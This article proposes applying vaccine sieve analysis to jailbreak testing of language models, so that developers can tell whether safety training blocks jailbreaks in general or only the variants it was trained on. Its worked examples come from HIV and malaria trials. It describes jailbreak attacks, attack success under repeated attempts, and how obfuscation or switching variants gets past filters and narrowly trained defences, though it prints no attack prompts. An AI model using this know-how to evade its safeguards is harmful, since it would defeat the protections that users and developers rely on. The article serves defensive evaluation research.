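# Sieve analysis for jailbreak-resistance training: estimating which attack variants a safety intervention blocks

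## Vaccine trials, jailbreak tests and the question they share

Sieve analysis is a set of statistical methods for finding out whether a vaccine protects better against some variants of a pathogen than against others. The name compares the vaccine to a sieve, which holds back some variants and lets others through. In *Sieve analysis*, Gilbert, Self and colleagues (2001) surveyed reports of vaccine trials and found a lack of systematic, quantitative work on this question. They described tools for answering it and applied them to data on infections from trials of vaccines against cholera, HIV-1, hepatitis B, rotavirus and pneumococcus.

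Developers of large language models face a similar question. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but some users get round the refusals with specially built prompts called jailbreaks, which come in many variants. When a round of safety training lowers the share of jailbreaks that succeed, the developer needs to know whether the model now resists jailbreaks in general or only those that resemble its training examples. Sieve analysis looks suited to this question, but as of December 2026 no published study appears to have applied it to jailbreak data. Doing so would require deciding what in a jailbreak test corresponds to the infected person, the exposure and the strain, and then checking which assumptions of the vaccine methods still hold.

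### Vaccine trials and vaccine efficacy

In a randomised vaccine trial, researchers recruit uninfected volunteers and randomly assign each one to receive the vaccine or a placebo, an injection with no active ingredient. This makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including how often their members are exposed to the pathogen. The researchers then follow both groups and count infections.

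HVTN 705, an HIV vaccine trial in five southern African countries, followed this pattern. Its staff enrolled HIV-negative women aged 18 to 35 and gave half of them the vaccine regimen and the other half salt water, at months 0, 3, 6 and 12. The trial was double-blind, meaning neither the women nor the staff treating them knew who was getting which. The women took regular HIV tests for at least two years, and the main analysis counted infections diagnosed between month 7 and month 24.

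The standard summary of such a trial is vaccine efficacy (VE):

VE = 1 − (infection rate in the vaccine group ÷ infection rate in the placebo group)

In a hypothetical trial with 5,000 people in each group, 100 placebo recipients and 20 vaccine recipients catch the disease. The infection rates are 2% and 0.4%, so vaccine efficacy (VE) is 1 − 0.4/2, or 80%. Yale Medicine explains that such a figure means vaccinated people had an 80% lower risk than people who got the placebo. It does not mean that 20% of vaccinated people fell ill. Calculating VE requires the placebo group, because 20 infections among 5,000 vaccinated people could reflect an effective vaccine or just a season with little disease. A VE of zero means the vaccine made no difference, and a negative VE means the vaccine group had the higher infection rate.

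A single VE figure pools every variant in circulation. *Malaria Genomics, Vaccine Development, and Microbiome*, a review article, reports separate figures for RTS,S, a malaria vaccine built from a protein of one parasite strain. Over a year, efficacy was 50.3% against parasites that matched the vaccine in the relevant stretch of that protein and 33.4% against parasites that did not. Vaccine researchers call these variants matched and mismatched. They call the feature that separates the variants a mark, and they can observe it only in people who became infected.

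The split can be much larger, which calls for more suspicion. In HVTN 705 the overall VE was 14.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −22.0% to 39.5%, so the trial gave no good evidence of any protection. In *Quantifying how HIV-1 envelope sequence features impact vaccine efficacy*, Juraska, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the viruses that had infected the participants. Estimated VE was 91.7% against infections in which at least 99% of a person's viral sequences carried a particular amino acid at one position of the virus's outer protein, and −7.0% against all other infections. The contrast survived a correction for the number of features tested, but they treat it as a hypothesis for later work, partly because the position lies outside the portion of the protein that the vaccine contained. Most of the features they examined showed no difference.

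### Jailbreaks and the defences against them

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to draw out a response the model would normally refuse to give. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hazards, such as violent crime and privacy violations, from attacks, such as role-play and encoding. The same attack can be used with any hazard. The benchmark put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then inside eleven attacks. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them, but three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. One explanation Maple and colleagues consider is that these models reacted to the familiar form of a jailbreak and not to the harmful request inside it. Such a model might do well against familiar jailbreaks and badly against ones that look different.

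Refusal training is a safety intervention in which developers train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, so that it learns to decline similar requests. Adversarial training adds known attacks to those examples, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as almost ubiquitous on state-of-the-art models. It is also the safety intervention most like a vaccine, because the attacks developers choose for training correspond to the vaccine strain.

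Other defences leave the model as it is and put a filter around it. An input classifier is a separate program, often a language model, that reads the user's prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. An output classifier does the same for the model's response. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses both. The output classifier stops many common jailbreaks, and the input classifier catches attempts to get round the output classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that reads each response together with its prompt, after testers had found attacks that look harmless to a filter that reads only the prompt or only the response. Filters raise the same worry as adversarial training. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), they are useful against known attack patterns, but obfuscation or indirect phrasing can often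 defeat text-based filters.

### How a jailbreak test runs

A jailbreak test starts with a list of goals, which are harmful requests that an attack tries to get the model to answer. The tester uses an attack variant to turn a goal into a prompt. The model responds, and a judge, either a person or a program, decides whether the response counts as a success. Each prompt and its response make up an attempt. A target is one goal put to one version of a model, and testers usually attack a target many times because real attackers do. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, point out that an attacker can automate thousands of attempts and needs only one to work.

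The share of goals that fall is the attack success rate, or ASR, and it depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. ASR@1 is the success rate with a single attempt per goal. ASR@N is the share of goals on which at least one of N attempts succeeds:

ASR@N = (goals with at least one success in N attempts) ÷ (all goals)

If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, ASR@1 would be 5% and ASR@10 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real attempts on the same goal are seldom independent, because some goals are much easier to get answered than others, but the success rate can still rise steeply with more attempts. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers get past current safeguards within ten attempts about half the time.

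The number of attempts can also change which attack looks worse. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack trailed another at ASR@1 but had overtaken it by ASR@15. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken jailbreak comparisons to a randomised trial of a medical treatment. Their example of a bad comparison is three-year survival under one treatment against two-year survival under another. Jailbreak studies often compare success rates that differ in a similar way.

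With goals, attempts and judge held fixed, a test can compare a model before and after a safety intervention. The counterpart of VE, here called intervention efficacy, is:

Intervention efficacy = 1 − (ASR on the defended model ÷ ASR on the undefended model)

The undefended model serves as the placebo group. The MLCommons benchmark makes a different comparison, between a single model's results with and without attacks. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, already calculate something very close to intervention efficacy. For each attack, they calculate the percentage by which a defence reduces the success rate. They then average these percentages over all attacks to get one score per defence, which doesn't show how the reduction differs between attacks.

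### Two interventions with the same overall rate

The following numbers are invented. A tester tries four attack variants, A to D, once on each of 200 goals. Each variant succeeds on 80 goals against the undefended model. The developer then tries two interventions, both of which use examples of A and B in training.

| Successes out of 200 | Undefended | Broad intervention | Narrow intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
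| Variant A (in training) | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Variant B (in training) | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Variant C (not in training) | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Variant D (not in training) | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| All variants | 320 of 800 (40%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Overall intervention efficacy | | 50% | 50% |

Both interventions halve total success, and averaging the efficacy over the four variants, as Luo and Han do, also gives 50% for each. But the broad intervention halves the success of every variant, while the narrow one blocks A and B completely and has no effect on C and D.

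The difference between the two interventions appears when attackers use only C and D. Their success rate is then 20% against the broad intervention and 40% against the narrow one, and 40% is also the rate with no intervention. With four independent attempts per goal, all using C or D, attackers would succeed on 59% of goals against the broad intervention and 87% against the narrow one, which is again the rate with no intervention.

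The overall score also depends on which variants the tester includes. If three of the four variants had come from the training set, the narrow intervention would have scored 75% and the broad one still 50%, with no change in either model. A developer who tests mostly on attacks used in training will therefore tend to prefer the narrow intervention.

Attackers do switch attacks. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as normal for adversaries to develop new attacks once a defence blocks the old ones. Switching can also help an attacker who faces no new defence. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran three variants of one attack on 100 goals against Mistral-7B, a small open model. The best variant succeeded on 69 goals, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88, so an attacker who used only the best variant would have missed 19 goals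 that the other two reached.

Real defences fall at various points between the broad and the narrow case. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) comes closest so far to comparing matched and mismatched attacks. For each of six attack strategies, the researchers took one successful example, generated many similar prompts from it, and let several defences adapt to them. They then tested the defences on the same strategies and on unseen variants. The best defence, a retrained input classifier, cut attack success by 99.6% on the familiar attacks and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. This left 0.4% and 6.4% of the original success, a sixteenfold difference. A second defence, which filtered prompts by text patterns, did nearly as well on familiar attacks but lost much more of its effect on unseen ones, so a test on familiar attacks alone would have understated the difference between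 the two defences.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It describes a defence that rescales selected internal components of a model. A version trained on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% for the version whose training included two families of jailbreak. Training on particular attacks therefore does not seem necessary for protection against them, at least with this method.

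Results from deployed models are harder to interpret. Luo and Han found that fixed-persona attacks on GPT-4o succeeded on none of their goals, fewer than plain requests did, while one attack that disguises the request succeeded on 98%. They suspect that safety training had targeted the personas. They may well be right, and GPT-4o would then be a case of narrow protection. But without a version of GPT-4o that lacked this training, they could not measure how well the persona attacks would otherwise have worked.

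Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten classifiers on prompts from public benchmarks and on 145 new ones. The most accurate classifier overall scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, while another scored only 6.5 points lower on the new ones. Young infers that the training data included public prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many of them presented the harmful request as research or business. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to run both sets of prompts on a version of the classifier that had never trained on the public ones, and see whether its accuracy still dropped as much on the new ones.

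## What a sieve effect is

Vaccine researchers test for selective protection by calculating efficacy separately for each variant and comparing the results. The method comes from HIV research. In *Statistical methods for assessing differential vaccine protection against human immunodeficiency virus types*, Gilbert, Self and Ashby (1998) described circulating strains as passing through a natural barrier to infection that everyone has, then through a second barrier that the vaccine adds in vaccinated people. If the second barrier stops some strains more than others, the mix of strains will differ between infected vaccine recipients and infected placebo recipients.

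The mark that separates the strains may be a category, such as matched or mismatched, or a number, such as genetic distance from the vaccine strain. In either case it describes the infection and not the person, as Edlefsen (2012), in *Evaluating the dependence of a non-leaky intervention's partial efficacy*, points out. Age and sex are therefore not marks. Efficacy against variant j, or mark-specific efficacy, is:

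VE(j) = 1 − (rate of infection with variant j in the vaccine group ÷ rate of infection with variant j in the placebo group)

There is a sieve effect if VE(j) is not the same for every j. The null hypothesis is that it is the same. Gilbert (2017), in *Introduction to Sieve Analysis of Pathogen Sequences*, allows for efficacy to fall as variants become less like the vaccine strain, or to differ between variants in any other pattern. In the previous section's invented examples, the narrow safety intervention shows an extreme sieve effect and the broad one shows none.

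### Estimating the effect from infected people alone

Suppose that researchers give a vaccine to 1,000 people and a placebo to 1,000 others, with these invented results:

| | Vaccine (1,000 people) | Placebo (1,000 people) | VE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched infections | 10 | 40 | 75% |
| Mismatched infections | 18 | 20 | 10% |
| All infections | 28 | 60 | 53% |

The overall VE of 53% is the average of the other two, 75% and 10%, weighted by each variant's share of the placebo infections (two thirds and one third). The same vaccine would have a lower overall VE where mismatched variants caused most infections.

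Now suppose that the researchers have data only on the 88 people who became infected. They can still compare the mix of variants in the two groups:

(18 ÷ 10) ÷ (20 ÷ 40) = 1.8 ÷ 0.5 = 3.6

This case-only ratio equals the ratio of the risks that remain after vaccination. Vaccinated people have 90% of the placebo group's risk of a mismatched infection and 25% of its risk of a matched one. Dividing 0.90 by 0.25 also gives 3.6. If the vaccine protected equally against both variants, the ratio would be 1.

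The two calculations agree because any factor that affects a whole group, or affects a variant equally in both groups, cancels out. The number of matched infections in the placebo group depends on the group's size, how often its members are exposed to matched variants, and how often exposure leads to infection. The same factors apply in the vaccine group, but the number is multiplied by the fraction of risk that remains after vaccination. Dividing mismatched by matched infections within each group cancels the group's size. Dividing one group's ratio by the other's then cancels each variant's frequency and infectiousness, so the researchers don't need to know who was exposed to what.

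They can't recover either VE this way. As Shao (2017), in *Accounting for subject-level heterogeneity in sieve analysis of vaccine efficacy*, explains, counts of strains among infected people support inference about the ratio but not about the strain-specific risks behind it. The same 88 infections could have come from very different vaccines, depending on the size of the vaccine group:

| People in vaccine group (placebo group fixed at 1,000) | VE, matched | VE, mismatched | Case-only ratio |
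|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | −80% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 10% | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 91% | 3.6 |

The vaccine in the first row nearly doubles the risk of a mismatched infection, while the one in the last row protects very well against both variants. So a large ratio is not evidence that a vaccine fails against mismatched variants.

The precision of the ratio depends mostly on the smallest of the four counts. The standard error of its logarithm is approximately √(1/10 + 1/18 + 1/40 + 1/20), or 0.48, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 9.2. Recruiting more people would narrow the interval only if it led to more infections. For more than two variants, or to adjust for features of the participants, Gilbert and colleagues used multinomial logistic regression, a model that predicts which variant an infected person carries. With two variants and no adjustment, it gives the same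 ratio of 3.6. Gilbert (2000), in *Comparison of competing risks failure time methods and time-independent methods*, later considered hazard models, which also use the time of each infection.

### The assumption about exposure

The case-only ratio measures selective protection only if both groups are exposed to the same mix of variants. Suppose a vaccine does nothing, but its recipients happen to be exposed to matched variants less often and mismatched variants more often than the placebo group. The vaccine group might have 30 matched and 30 mismatched infections, while the placebo group has 40 matched and 20 mismatched. The ratio would be 2 even though the vaccine had no effect.

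Randomisation makes such a difference unlikely at the start of a trial, and blinding helps prevent one from developing later, since people who don't know what they received have no reason to behave differently. If vaccinated people did take more risks, and their exposure to every variant rose by the same factor, each VE estimate would be too low but the ratio would stay about right, at least while infections were rare.

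Gilbert (2001), in *Interpretability and robustness of sieve analysis models for assessing HIV strain variations*, examined the assumption of equal exposure along with three others, partly by simulating an HIV vaccine trial in Bangkok. The other three are that the vaccine lowers every recipient's risk per contact by the same proportion, that people within a group are otherwise equally susceptible, and that the relative frequency of the strains stays constant during the trial. The models were robust to changes in strain frequency. Uneven protection caused some bias, and an extended model could allow for uneven susceptibility. Gilbert judged only equal exposure to be essential. A comparison of jailbreaks from before and after a safety update has neither randomisation nor blinding to support that assumption.

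### Findings that resemble a sieve effect

A variant can be common among vaccinated people who fall ill even if the vaccine protects equally well against all variants. In the trial of RTS,S, the malaria vaccine described in the previous section, 94% of the infections analysed in vaccinated children aged 5 to 17 months were mismatched, compared with 93% in the control group. Mismatched parasites were common where the children lived, so the 94% alone doesn't show a gap in the vaccine's protection. For the same reason, a list of the jailbreaks that still succeed after safety training is weak evidence of what the training blocked.

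A difference in efficacy between groups of people is also separate from a sieve effect. *Introduction to Sieve Analysis of Pathogen Sequences* (Follmann, Gilbert and colleagues, 2017) reports that RTS,S had an efficacy of 56% in the older children and 31% in infants first vaccinated at 6 to 12 weeks. This difference lies in the recipients rather than the parasites. In an extreme case, a vaccine might protect half its recipients completely against every variant and do nothing for the other half. With the placebo counts from the worked example, there would be 20 matched and 10 mismatched infections among the vaccinated, giving a VE of 50% against each and a ratio of 1.

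Uneven protection between people can still distort the estimate when infections are very common. Shao cites simulations by Gilbert in which the bias reached 20% and false positives became more frequent. This happened when more than 70% of unvaccinated people became infected and one strain was three times as prevalent as the other. Vaccine trials rarely come near 70%, since typically fewer than 10% of unvaccinated participants reach the endpoint. Jailbreak success rates can easily exceed 70%, and one attack in Luo and Han's study succeeded on 98% of goals.

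Overall efficacy is also a poor guide to whether a sieve effect exists. A vaccine with 90% efficacy against every variant has no sieve effect, while one with zero overall efficacy can have a large one. If the vaccine group in the worked example had 25 matched and 35 mismatched infections, each group would have 60 infections and overall VE would be zero. VE would be 37.5% against matched variants and −75% against mismatched ones, and the ratio of their relative risks would be 2.8. Overall VE is a weighted average of the VEs against each variant, so if it is exactly zero and there is a sieve effect, VE against at least one variant must be negative.

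Real trials are harder to interpret. In the STEP trial of an HIV vaccine, the infection rate was about 1.5 times as high with the vaccine as with the placebo, yet researchers found a difference between the viruses in the two groups. Edlefsen suggests that the immune response may have changed how the virus evolved after infection. Another HIV vaccine trial, HVTN 505, also showed no protection, with a hazard ratio of 1.25 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.21). *Sieve analysis of breakthrough HIV-1 sequences in HVTN 505* still describes signs of vaccine pressure on the virus. According to Juraska and colleagues, the data could not show whether the vaccine had blocked certain viruses or changed them after infection. Only the first would mean that the vaccine's efficacy against infection differed between viruses.

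### RV144 and the hopes it raised

RV144 tested an HIV vaccine regimen on about 16,400 adults in Thailand between 2004 and 2009. Half received a placebo. The other half received four injections of a canarypox-based vaccine over six months, plus a protein vaccine at the last two visits. Overall vaccine efficacy (VE) was 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 51%.

Blood tests on vaccinated participants had linked antibodies against V1V2, a region of the virus's outer protein, to a lower risk of infection. The antibodies might have prevented infections, or they might have marked people who were at lower risk anyway. Rolland, Edlefsen and colleagues (2012), in *Increased HIV-1 vaccine efficacy against viruses with genetic signatures in Env-V2*, looked for further evidence in the viruses. If the antibodies did protect people, the vaccine should have blocked viruses with some versions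 of this region more often than viruses with others.

Of 125 people infected during the trial, *CD8 and CD4 Epitope Predictions in RV144* reports that researchers sequenced viruses from 121, and 110 of these had the same subtype. Rolland and colleagues analysed those 110, of whom 44 had received the vaccine and 66 the placebo. They selected 15 positions that antibodies were likely to target, and VE differed significantly at two of them:

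| Infecting virus | Vaccine cases | Placebo cases | VE (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched at position 169 | 30 | 57 | 48% (18% to 66%) |
| Mismatched at position 169 | 14 | 9 | −55% (−258% to 33%) |
| Matched at position 181 | 40 | 48 | 17% (−26% to 45%) |
| Mismatched at position 181 | 4 | 18 | 78% (35% to 93%) |

At position 169, the vaccine protected better against viruses that matched it, as expected. The case-only ratio from these counts is 2.96. Rolland and colleagues' model, which also uses the time of infection, gave 2.73, with an interval from 1.08 to 6.92. At position 181, the vaccine protected better against viruses that did not match it, which nobody had predicted. Rolland and colleagues offered several explanations, including that position 181 is only a marker for some other, unidentified feature of the virus. VE was 80% against viruses matched at 169 and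 mismatched at 181, the figure given in the U.S. Military HIV Research Program's press release *Findings Reinforce A Specific Target on the Virus for Vaccines*. This estimate rests on 18 infections, 3 in the vaccine group and 15 in the placebo group.

The result at position 169 is almost as fragile. If two of the 14 mismatched viruses in the vaccine group had been matched instead, the simple confidence interval for the case-only ratio would run from 0.9 to 6.2, which includes 1 (no effect). In a later analysis reported in Gilbert's lecture, which adjusted for age, gender and risk behaviour, VE was 46% against matched viruses and −39% against mismatched ones. This is reassuring about the statistical method, but the data come from the same trial, so the analysis does not replicate the finding.

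A search of the whole viral genome gave less encouraging results. In *Comprehensive Sieve Analysis of Breakthrough HIV-1 Sequences in the RV144 Vaccine Efficacy Trial*, Edlefsen, Rolland and colleagues (2015) tested 453 variable positions in the proteins that the vaccine contained. They found 19 where the groups differed at the 5% level by at least one of three methods. A single method with an error rate of exactly 5% would produce about 23 such positions by chance. Only one of the 19 survived correction for the number of tests, and it was neither position 169 nor 181. They also found 37 such positions in parts of the virus that the vaccine did not contain, and concluded that the vaccine probably had little to do with most of the differences.

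Positions 169 and 181 are more credible than the rest of that list. Rolland and colleagues had a reason to look in this region, and testing 15 positions at the 5% level should produce fewer than one false positive on average. A real sieve effect at 169 is therefore plausible but hardly established. Small numbers of infections are a general problem in this field. Past HIV vaccine trials recorded between 47 and 368 each, according to *SieveSifter*.

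*Advancing Toward HIV-1 Vaccine Efficacy through the Intersections of Immune Correlates*, a 2013 review, called position 169 a critical site of immune pressure and used it to propose a way of raising efficacy in follow-up trials. Researchers then adapted the RV144 regimen for southern Africa, where a different HIV subtype dominates. They changed the strains in the vaccine, replaced the adjuvant (the ingredient that strengthens the immune response) and added booster injections. Early results were promising. In HVTN 100, a small safety trial, about 80% of participants developed high levels of antibodies against V1V2, according to *Progress and Recent Developments in HIV Vaccine Research*.

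The efficacy trial that followed, HVTN 702, enrolled 5,404 adults at 14 South African sites. The regimen showed no efficacy, and the organisers stopped the trial early, as *Computationally Selected Multivalent HIV-1 Subtype C Vaccine Protects Against Heterologous SHIV Challenge* recounts. HVTN 705, which tested another regimen, produced no sieve effect in V1V2 either. Neither trial refutes the RV144 result, because the vaccines, viruses and participants all differed. Researchers had hoped that antibodies against this region would protect people elsewhere, but so far they have not. Even a real sieve effect in one trial is weak evidence about how well a modified vaccine will work against other variants.

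### RTS,S and a larger set of infections

The RTS,S trial supplied far more data. Investigators randomly assigned children at 11 African sites to RTS,S or a control vaccine in a two-to-one ratio. Neafsey, Juraska and colleagues (2015) examined the children aged 5 to 17 months who had received all three doses on schedule, 4,577 in the RTS,S group and 2,335 in the control group. They counted each child's first episode of clinical malaria within a year and sequenced part of the circumsporozoite protein, the parasite protein the vaccine is based on. A parasite counted as matched only if it was identical to the vaccine strain throughout that part.

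| | RTS,S cases | Control cases | Cumulative VE (95% confidence interval) | Hazard-based VE (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 72 | 67 | 50.3% (34.6% to 62.3%) | 62.7% (51.6% to 71.3%) |
| Mismatched | 1,109 | 842 | 33.4% (29.3% to 37.2%) | 54.2% (49.9% to 58.1%) |

The RTS,S group has more cases of both kinds only because it was about twice as large. Cumulative VE compares the groups by the share of children who had malaria by the end of the year, and hazard-based VE compares them by the rate at which children who had not yet had malaria fell ill. The p-value for the difference between matched and mismatched parasites was 0.04 on the cumulative measure and 0.06 on the hazard-based one. The case-only ratio is 1.23, the same as the ratio of the hazard-based figures (0.458 ÷ 0.373). The effect is much smaller than the RV144 estimates. Even with 2,090 infections, the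 comparison depends heavily on the 139 matched ones.

Neafsey and colleagues also examined SERA-2, a parasite protein that the vaccine does not contain. A flaw in the sequencing or analysis that created spurious sieve effects might have produced one there too, but they found none. They also found no sieve effect in infants aged 6 to 12 weeks, although the vaccine gave those infants some protection. Nobody has a firm explanation for the difference between the age groups. The possibilities that Neafsey and colleagues raise include maternal antibodies and interactions with other vaccines.

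They warn that the main result could be a false positive. Of 28 further tests on shorter stretches and single positions of the protein, none passed the strictest correction for multiple testing, and eleven passed a looser one designed so that at least 80% of passing results should be real. Earlier and smaller trials of RTS,S vaccines had found no such effect, though they had less power to detect one. The evidence for a modest sieve effect in older children is stronger than any from RV144, but not conclusive.

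If the effect is real, its practical importance depends on which parasites are circulating. Overall cumulative VE was 34.7%, barely above the 33.4% against mismatched parasites, because more than 90% of infections were mismatched. Follmann and colleagues estimate that vaccinating 10,000 children of this age prevents about 160 matched and 1,200 mismatched cases in a year. They suggest that the vaccine produces one form of protection against any parasite and an additional form that requires an exact match.

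## What counts as a host, an exposure and a variant in a jailbreak test

A sieve analysis requires specifying who was at risk, what counted as an exposure and which variant got through. These are obvious in a vaccine trial but not in a jailbreak test. Nobody appears to have published a mapping between the two, so the one below is a proposal.

| Vaccine study | Jailbreak test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
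| Person or animal | Target (one goal put to one version of a model) | The same goal can go to both versions |
| Vaccine | Safety intervention | All defended targets usually share one training run |
| Placebo group | Targets on the undefended model | Little, if the two versions differ only in the intervention |
| Exposure | Attempt | The tester can choose and record every attempt |
| Pathogen variant | Attack variant | One prompt can combine several variants |
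| Infection | Attempt that the judge counts as a success | Plain requests sometimes succeed too |
| Founder virus (a virus that establishes an infection) | One success within a batch of attempts | The tester can trace each success to its prompt |

The rows on variants and infection need extra rules. Perényi and Stensrud (2024), in *Variant Specific Treatment Effects with Applications in Vaccine Studies*, formally set out the assumptions a sieve analysis needs, including that nobody becomes infected without exposure and that exposure to one variant cannot cause infection with another. Both assumptions are safe for HIV, but either can fail for jailbreaks. Plain harmful requests drew some unsafe responses in the MLCommons benchmark, and it would be wrong to credit such successes to role-play or encoding. A tester can therefore treat the plain request as its own variant. A prompt that combines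 role-play with encoding also needs its own label, which the tester should assign before seeing the results.

### Why the target is the unit

Treating the model as the host creates two problems, even though the model receives safety training much as a person receives a vaccine. A comparison of one model before and after training would have only one host in each group. A success on any goal would also count the whole model as infected, although the same model may refuse the next goal.

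Goals are more like people in that some are much more susceptible than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran two families of attack against a set of defences. In a statistical model that gave each goal its own baseline, differences between goals accounted for about 69% of the variation in success under one family and 39% under the other. But a goal is neither vaccinated nor unvaccinated, because the tester puts the same goal to both the defended and the undefended model.

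A target is a pair of one goal and one model, so a test of 200 goals on two versions of a model has 400 targets. The analysis can treat each target as a host because it has its own susceptibility, it is either defended or undefended, and attempts on it either succeed or fail.

The definition of a target also includes the model's settings. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts while varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution of success across prompts changed greatly. If the two versions ran at different temperatures, a tester could mistake the effect of temperature for an effect of the training.

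### The same goals on both models

In a vaccine trial, each person receives either the vaccine or the placebo, so nobody can observe how the same person would have fared in the other group. A jailbreak tester can try the same goal, and even the same prompt, on the models with and without the safety intervention, so each goal serves as its own control.

Testing both models on the same prompts makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a tester sends one prompt for each of 100 goals to both models, with these invented results: 18 prompts succeed on both, 22 only on the undefended model, 2 only on the defended one and 58 on neither. The success rates are 40% and 20%, so intervention efficacy is 50%. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 68%. Accounting for the pairing narrows it to between 30% and 64%. Without pairing, the same precision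 would require about 183 goals on each model.

Pairing also helps when comparing variants. Perényi and Stensrud point out that people exposed to one variant may differ from people exposed to another. They cite a study of SARS-CoV-2 in Chile, where one variant dominated in two regions and a different one was the most common elsewhere. If a vaccine seemed to work better against one of them, differences between the people in those places could be the reason. A jailbreak tester can avoid this problem by trying every variant on every goal.

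### Why one defended model is not enough

Adding goals does not make up for having only one defended model. Ten thousand goals would give a precise result for that model, but would not show how the same training would turn out with a different seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how much the seed can matter by training five models on the same data with the same settings. The largest difference was in a small Llama model, which had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. This training made the models less safe, so the difference may not be the same size in safety training.

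*DACE* (2026) ran two safety-training methods with three seeds each. On WildJailBreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, the methods' average success rates differed by 12.83 percentage points, while the standard deviations between seeds were 1.55 and 0.70 points. Chance differences between training runs can hardly explain that gap. But on measures of benign compliance and instruction following, the differences between the methods were small enough to be seed noise. Distinguishing these two cases requires more than one run of each method.

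For a sieve analysis, it matters even more whether repeated runs are vulnerable to the same attacks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, with 20 responses per model to each prompt. Every base model went through the same safety training twice, with different seeds. The two resulting copies of a base model broke on nearly the same jailbreaks, but models from separate pretraining runs on the same data broke on noticeably different ones.

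The pattern should therefore be fairly stable between safety-training runs, which helps a developer who wants to know what a method does to one particular base model. The copies could still differ in overall harmfulness, as the fine-tuning study found, because agreement was measured by correlation across prompts, which stays the same if one copy is uniformly more vulnerable than the other.

The number of runs should depend on the claim. One run is enough for a claim about a model that the developer is about to release. A claim about a training method needs several runs, and a claim that extends to other base models also needs several base models. The analyst should calculate the difference in efficacy between variants for each run and then see how much it varies between runs. For example, if the standard deviation between runs were 4 percentage points, this variation would give the average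 of five runs a standard error of about 1.8 points. With one run, it would be 4 points, however many goals the tester used.

### Challenge studies in monkeys

A jailbreak test most closely resembles an animal experiment in which researchers administer the exposures themselves. HIV researchers run such experiments by exposing monkeys to SIV, a related virus. For a long time they gave each monkey a single dose large enough to infect every unvaccinated animal, typically 10 to 100 times the dose that infects half of them.

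Regoes, Longini and colleagues (2005), in *Preclinical Assessment of HIV Vaccines and Microbicides by Repeated Low-Dose Virus Challenges*, argued that high doses of virus could hide useful protection. The drug zidovudine had failed to protect monkeys and mice against such doses, yet it prevented about two thirds of HIV transmissions from mother to child at birth. They proposed giving each animal repeated low doses until it became infected or reached a maximum number of challenges. In an invented example, five control animals become infected after 10 challenges in total, while four of five vaccinated animals become infected over 70 challenges. The risk of infection per challenge is 50% for the controls and 5.7% for the vaccinated animals, so the vaccine efficacy is 89%.

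In their simulations, each challenge infected an unvaccinated animal with probability one half. With five animals per group and a 90% effective vaccine, the repeated design detected the protection more than 95% of the time, while a single low-dose challenge of the same animals detected it only 15% of the time. A jailbreak test that attacks each goal until an attempt succeeds or N attempts have failed has the same structure. *Assessing vaccine effects in repeated low-dose challenge experiments* (Hudgens and Gilbert, 2009) presents methods for estimating the type and size of a vaccine's protection from repeated-challenge data.

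The design assumes that a failed challenge does not make the animal more resistant to the next one. *The Role of Exposure History on HIV Acquisition* (Regoes, 2012) tested this in control animals from seven studies and found no evidence of such an effect. However, even the most informative experiments could rule out only a large effect, such as a roughly 4.5-fold drop in susceptibility after the first challenge. The assumption is safer for a language model, which starts each new conversation with the same weights. It can still fail if the attacker continues the same conversation or the provider restricts accounts after suspicious requests.

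Regoes and colleagues also assumed in their main simulations that all animals in a group were equally susceptible. Regoes later found clear differences between animals in only one experiment, where researchers already knew of a gene that affected susceptibility. Jailbreak goals differ much more than the animals did, so methods from monkey studies need adjusting before they can be used for repeated attempts on easy and hard goals.

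#### Counting founder viruses

A dose of virus contains many viruses, and more than one may establish an infection. Researchers can estimate the number of these founder viruses by sequencing samples from an infected animal. Knowing this number is more informative than knowing only that the animal was infected, just as knowing that 30 of 100 jailbreak attempts on a target succeeded is more informative than knowing only that at least one did.

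*Adenovirus prime, Env protein boost vaccine protects against neutralization-resistant SIVsmE660 variants* (Keele, Li and colleagues, 2017) used founder counts in a sieve analysis. It compared a vaccine, the same vaccine with an added protein boost, and a sham injection. About 21% of the virus stock consisted of variants that antibodies have difficulty blocking. One experiment used up to 12 weekly low doses of this stock, and a second used a single dose 1,000 times as large.

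| | Sham injection | Vaccine | Vaccine with boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low doses: animals infected | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
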